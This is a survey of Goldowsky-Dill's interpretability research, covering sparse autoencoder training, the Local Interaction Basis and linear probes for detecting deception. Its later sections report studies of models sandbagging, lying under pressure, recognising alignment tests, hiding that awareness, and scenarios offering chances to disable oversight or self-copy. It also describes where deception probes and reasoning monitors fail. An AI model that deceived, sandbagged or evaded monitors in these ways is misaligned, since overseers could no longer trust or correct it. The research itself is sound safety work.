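Goldowsky-Dill's part of the analysis shows how features can be wasted in ordinary training. He studied a region of the layer 10 feature map with 593 features from the ordinary autoencoder and only 2 from the one that also matched later layers. They had no obvious theme, but they all pointed away from the direction in which the model's activations vary most, which mainly marks the first token of a text. The autoencoder with only 2 features there reproduced this direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and poorly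 elsewhere (0.262).

To test whether the poor reproduction mattered, he applied resampling ablation to that direction at every position after the first. The model's predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions he tested. Ordinary training had preserved a quantity that is prominent in the activations but hardly used by the model.

### A change of axes

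The other project tried to calculate the features instead of training a dictionary. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and that the features look tangled only because researchers describe the activations along the wrong axes. If so, a suitable rotation would be enough to separate them. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, allows for many more features than dimensions.

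The method works backwards from the last layer, and does two things at each:

1. It finds the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions that capture most of their variation. It drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that they vary equally.
2. It calculates how strongly a small change in each direction would affect each feature in the next layer. This table of sensitivities is the Jacobian. The method rotates the axes to line up with the Jacobian's singular vectors, drops directions with no effect, and scales the others by their importance.

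The researchers then drew a graph of how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, and deleted the weakest links until performance dropped. Goldowsky-Dill wrote the code for these deletion tests. The researchers compared the results with those from principal components alone, which don't account for what later layers use.

The results were mixed on small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across five trained copies, about 14 of the principal components in the middle layer seemed irrelevant to the answer, compared with 3 directions in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five copies, but fewer across the next layer in only three. Its features were not clearly easier to interpret.

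Goldowsky-Dill led the analysis of image classifiers, where the new basis gave its best results. The small networks sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, with an accuracy of only 47 to 48%. The new basis needed fewer links between every pair of layers than principal components did, and in one network 25 per pair were enough. It also represented the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction, while principal components spread it over several.

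The category explained only 54% of the variation along that direction, so the direction might have had another function too. To check, the researchers set its value for each image to the average for the correct category. This should have lowered accuracy if the other variation was useful. Accuracy instead rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that most of that variation was noise.

Bushnaq and colleagues reported that the method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, they could delete 80 to 95% of the links with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly better. Most features made little sense. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither description fitted the texts that activated it moderately. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new basis consistently needed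 fewer links, but they thought that even a similar gain in GPT-2 would not make its graph useful. They suspected that the basic assumption was wrong for language models, and they found the features from sparse autoencoders easier to understand.

Four directions in GPT-2 were clear, and position in the text explained about 97% of their variation. In a forum comment, Goldowsky-Dill worried that sparse autoencoders might instead learn features that mix a word's position with its meaning. He proposed calculating the share of each feature's variation that position explains. He would be satisfied if every share were near 0% or 100%, while values in between would suggest mixing. He also thought it made sense to handle position separately from the start. This is easy in models that never add position information to the residual stream, such as the one in the path patching study of induction, but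 harder in GPT-2.

### What came of both projects

End-to-end training saw limited use because it required so much computation, according to Karvonen (2025) in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. He trained autoencoders the ordinary way and added the output comparison only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This removed 20 to 50% of the extra loss. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in roughly half the time. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusted the language model to suit a finished autoencoder, so researchers are no longer explaining quite the same model.

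Karvonen's result supports the 2024 paper's method more than its diagnosis. If a brief correction at the end of training brings most of the benefit, ordinary training may already have found reasonable features, with an error that is easy to fix. A lower loss also did not reliably make the features more useful. On a set of practical tests, the correction improved some scores, such as how well single features match known concepts, and lowered others.

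Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey have since turned from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, so that each input needs only a few of them and each part is as simple as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept those aims but changed the method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the latest version to a whole language model, a small one with 67 million parameters. Goldowsky-Dill is not among the authors.

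Their test of what matters is stricter than path patching. Removing any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Two parts that cancel each other out therefore both count as important. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most. The method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. But the explanation failed when the adversary searched for longer. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

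The same paper adds to the earlier worry about end-to-end training. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced four layers at once with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer does to its input. When transcoders trained end-to-end on the original model's activations were tested on those activations, the best raised the loss by only 0.18. When they instead received the output of the preceding transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on the output of preceding transcoders failed when given the original activations. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that end-to-end training can produce transcoders that compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. The 2024 experiments could not have revealed this because they inserted only one autoencoder at a time.

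## Linear probes for deception and his views on white-box safety methods

A linear probe for deception only has to score deceptive responses higher than honest ones. It doesn't explain how a network produces its output, so it avoids the problem of dividing the network into the right parts. Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues built such a probe for strategic deception in 2025. Later researchers have mostly tested how well these probes work on deception unlike their training examples.

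### How a probe works

A probe takes the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at one layer of a model and computes a score:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

Logistic regression is usually used to find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. It converts each score $s$ into a probability of deception, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make that probability high on training examples labelled deceptive and low on those labelled honest. A response contains many tokens, so researchers often average the token scores to get a single score.

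As an invented example, suppose a model has only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and $b$ is zero. A response with activations 3 and 1 scores $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. Suppose four honest responses score −1, 0, 1 and 3, and four deceptive ones score 2, 4, 5 and 6. No threshold classifies all eight correctly. A threshold of 1.5 catches every deceptive response but also flags the honest one that scored 3, while a threshold of 3.5 flags no honest responses but misses the deceptive one that scored 2.

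To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the deceptive response scores higher in 15 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. When deception is rare, even a probe with a high AUROC can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 responses in 10,000 are deceptive and the probe flags 1% of honest ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most 10 deceptive responses.

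### The 2025 probe

The training data consisted of simple facts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that each fact appears twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers supply the response themselves, so only the instruction differs.

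In their own version, Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each response. The probe is therefore trained on the activations for "The blue whale is the..." but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. It has to learn how the instruction changed the model's activations.

The tests were very different from the training data. They included models that concealed insider trading and models that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Jayabahu (2026) gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999 in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Natarajan and colleagues describe this as surprisingly good generalisation, but also report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

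### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. They tested it on the model's own responses in ten datasets, some from the 2025 study and several from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. They also wrote new pairs of training instructions, each targeting a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

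| Test | AUROC with the original instructions | AUROC with the best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, with explicit prompts to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original instructions worked very well for explicit lies but were barely better than chance on sandbagging. On known facts, the ranking was worse than chance. Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain usable information. Those probes may have learned quirks of their datasets, but their success suggests that the main difficulty is finding a direction that works for deception in general.

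The wording of the instructions mattered most, accounting for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 71.0%. But no single wording solved the problem, and the best all-round probe, chosen on a small held-out sample, raised the mean only from 0.689 to 0.721.

The mean of 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. So they also generated scenarios for 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original for 12 of the 16, but was among the three best probes for only 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, but a developer may not be able to predict how a future model will deceive.

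Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, since the instructions matter much more than the facts. Some of their own examples don't fit this conclusion well. The original probe flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. They suggest that the probe may flag true statements as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. This could also help explain the result on known facts, where many of the lies came from models playing such roles.

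### What the training labels leave open

Jayabahu shows that a probe's training labels can cause it to score below chance, so such a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In his experiment, a model sees a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one. When the model talks to a rival, the two possible probes would rank its responses in opposite orders.

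Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. Even so, the truth was recoverable from the activations, although the first probe's score suggested it was gone. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the poor scores in other studies.

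The instruction pairs in the 2025 study are similarly ambiguous. Every deceptive training example follows an instruction to be deceptive, so a probe might learn to detect the instruction and miss a model that deceives without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts told the model whether to deceive. The other gave it only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived.

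The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% accuracy on spontaneous deception, averaged over honest and deceptive responses. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 93.4% on spontaneous deception and 98.0% on instructed deception. The 4.1-point gap on spontaneous deception is small, but the two sets of prompts had the same format, so this was an easier test than training on simple facts and testing on insider trading. The probes did much worse when they also had to identify the kind of deception. Those trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

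All these figures depend on the test cases being labelled correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. Their paper includes the 2025 probe study, which Bilal Chughtai also co-authored, among those that use fictional scenarios to encourage deception. A model in such a scenario may be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, with no intention of misleading anyone.

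Smith and colleagues raise two further problems. The first is that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, like a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it let out. To call the behaviour strategic, researchers would need to show that it depends on what the model expects Alice to believe. The second is that a prompt can change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

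If the labels are doubtful, a high AUROC shows only that a probe can reproduce them. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but confirming this would require trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Goldowsky-Dill led Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), a preliminary note on this ability, known as evaluation awareness. The note used five of Apollo's tests for scheming, in which the model works as an agent and explores a set of files. In four, the model finds an opportunity to act against its developers or users, for example by disabling oversight or copying itself to another server. In the fifth, it takes a multiple-choice exam and discovers that the developers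 will remove some of its knowledge if it does too well.

The researchers measured awareness in two ways. They had another language model extract any passage from Sonnet's written reasoning in which Sonnet recognised the test. They also showed models complete transcripts and asked for a best guess at why the interaction had taken place, keeping the question open-ended to avoid suggesting the answer.

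In one version of the exam scenario, Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in up to 33% of runs. The researchers thought this awareness very likely affected its behaviour there. In the other four scenarios, it sometimes recognised that the situation was artificial, but they found no case where it identified the specific act of subversion they were looking for. Models that didn't write out their reasoning mentioned a test in at most 1% of runs, though they may have recognised tests without mentioning them.

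When shown transcripts of those four scenarios, Sonnet 3.7 almost always identified them as alignment tests. But the results for this second measure varied with small changes in formatting, and Apollo Research called it noisy. In the note, Apollo recommended that developers check their models' reasoning for evaluation awareness during safety tests and share the full reasoning with outside evaluators.

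Researchers can look in a model's activations for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use. They used the difference between the average activations in the two contexts as the probe's direction. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of prompts, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

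Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to four sets of deception tests. It classified 100% of the insider trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-playing prompts as tests, but only 37% of a set called AI Liar. The 2025 deception-probe study used datasets with the same four names. They also noticed that scripted conversations containing deceptive acts tended to look more like tests than honest ones. If that holds generally, part of a deception probe's score could come from recognising tests.

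Anthropic has since found cases in which a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, took a situation to be a test but didn't say so. The cases emerged during the audit before the model's release, through a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. This training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases with other methods. The finding supports Apollo's warning that written reasoning reveals only part of a model's awareness.

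### His views on steering and safety cases

Commenting on other researchers' work on inference-time intervention, Goldowsky-Dill questioned whether steering had revealed a "truthfulness direction" or only a more careful style. He thought the automated judge got perhaps 10 to 20% of responses wrong and wanted to see scores from human judges. He also pointed out that giving the model a few example answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention.

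Later experiments give further reason not to equate steering with reading a concept. Luikham steered the model away from fabrication using a direction taken from the last token before spontaneous responses began. This made 86% of previously fabricated responses honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, though the number of cases was small. Yet a probe at the same position could barely detect spontaneous deception, with 53% accuracy.

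Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. Their probes could distinguish tests from real use, but steering with them recovered less than 5% of the accuracy the model lost when told to sandbag. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in real use recovered 83%. A direction can therefore work well for detection or for control without working well for both.

His most detailed comment on safety was about Roger Grosse's sketch of how interpretability could support a safety case. Developers would look for features representing, for example, an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw a model if these were active more than a handful of times in use. Goldowsky-Dill asked how developers would find such features. Methods such as sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that are active on some of their training data, and a safe model should almost never activate the harmful ones.

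He considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could learn the features from a model before its safety training, from scripted examples of harmful behaviour, or by disturbing a model's activations until it misbehaves. Telling the model to misbehave would probably not be enough, since a good model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when instructed to.

Deception is easier to study because it also occurs in harmless settings. A model might lie while playing a shady car salesman or a player in the party game Mafia. A feature learned from these examples might also be active when the model assures someone that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this transfer likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. They would need realistic examples of scheming models, which are hard to build. Waiting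 to catch a real one would be "a risky game", which he saw as a good reason to pursue control strategies.

The later probe studies support his caution. Natarajan and colleagues found that transfer from simple lies to other kinds of deception ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. A developer who had tested only explicit lies would have had no warning of the failures.

His position is also close to that of the 2025 review he co-wrote. In it, Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, and then confirm these by intervening on the network. They set a lower standard for monitoring. A method that can't distinguish a model recognising deception from one engaging in it may still be useful, because it would catch models that deceive, though with more false alarms, including on fiction and role-play. They think white-box evaluations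 are probably feasible already, but call for tests on data that differ from the training examples.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this more practical use of white-box methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

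Monitoring activations is becoming more urgent, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Sonnet 3.7 note's advice to read the full reasoning therefore offers less protection than it did in 2025.

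Lindsey also wants interpretability to help explain why models have misbehaved, including in recent incidents where they attacked real computer systems. A probe's alarm may not be enough to explain the behaviour. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
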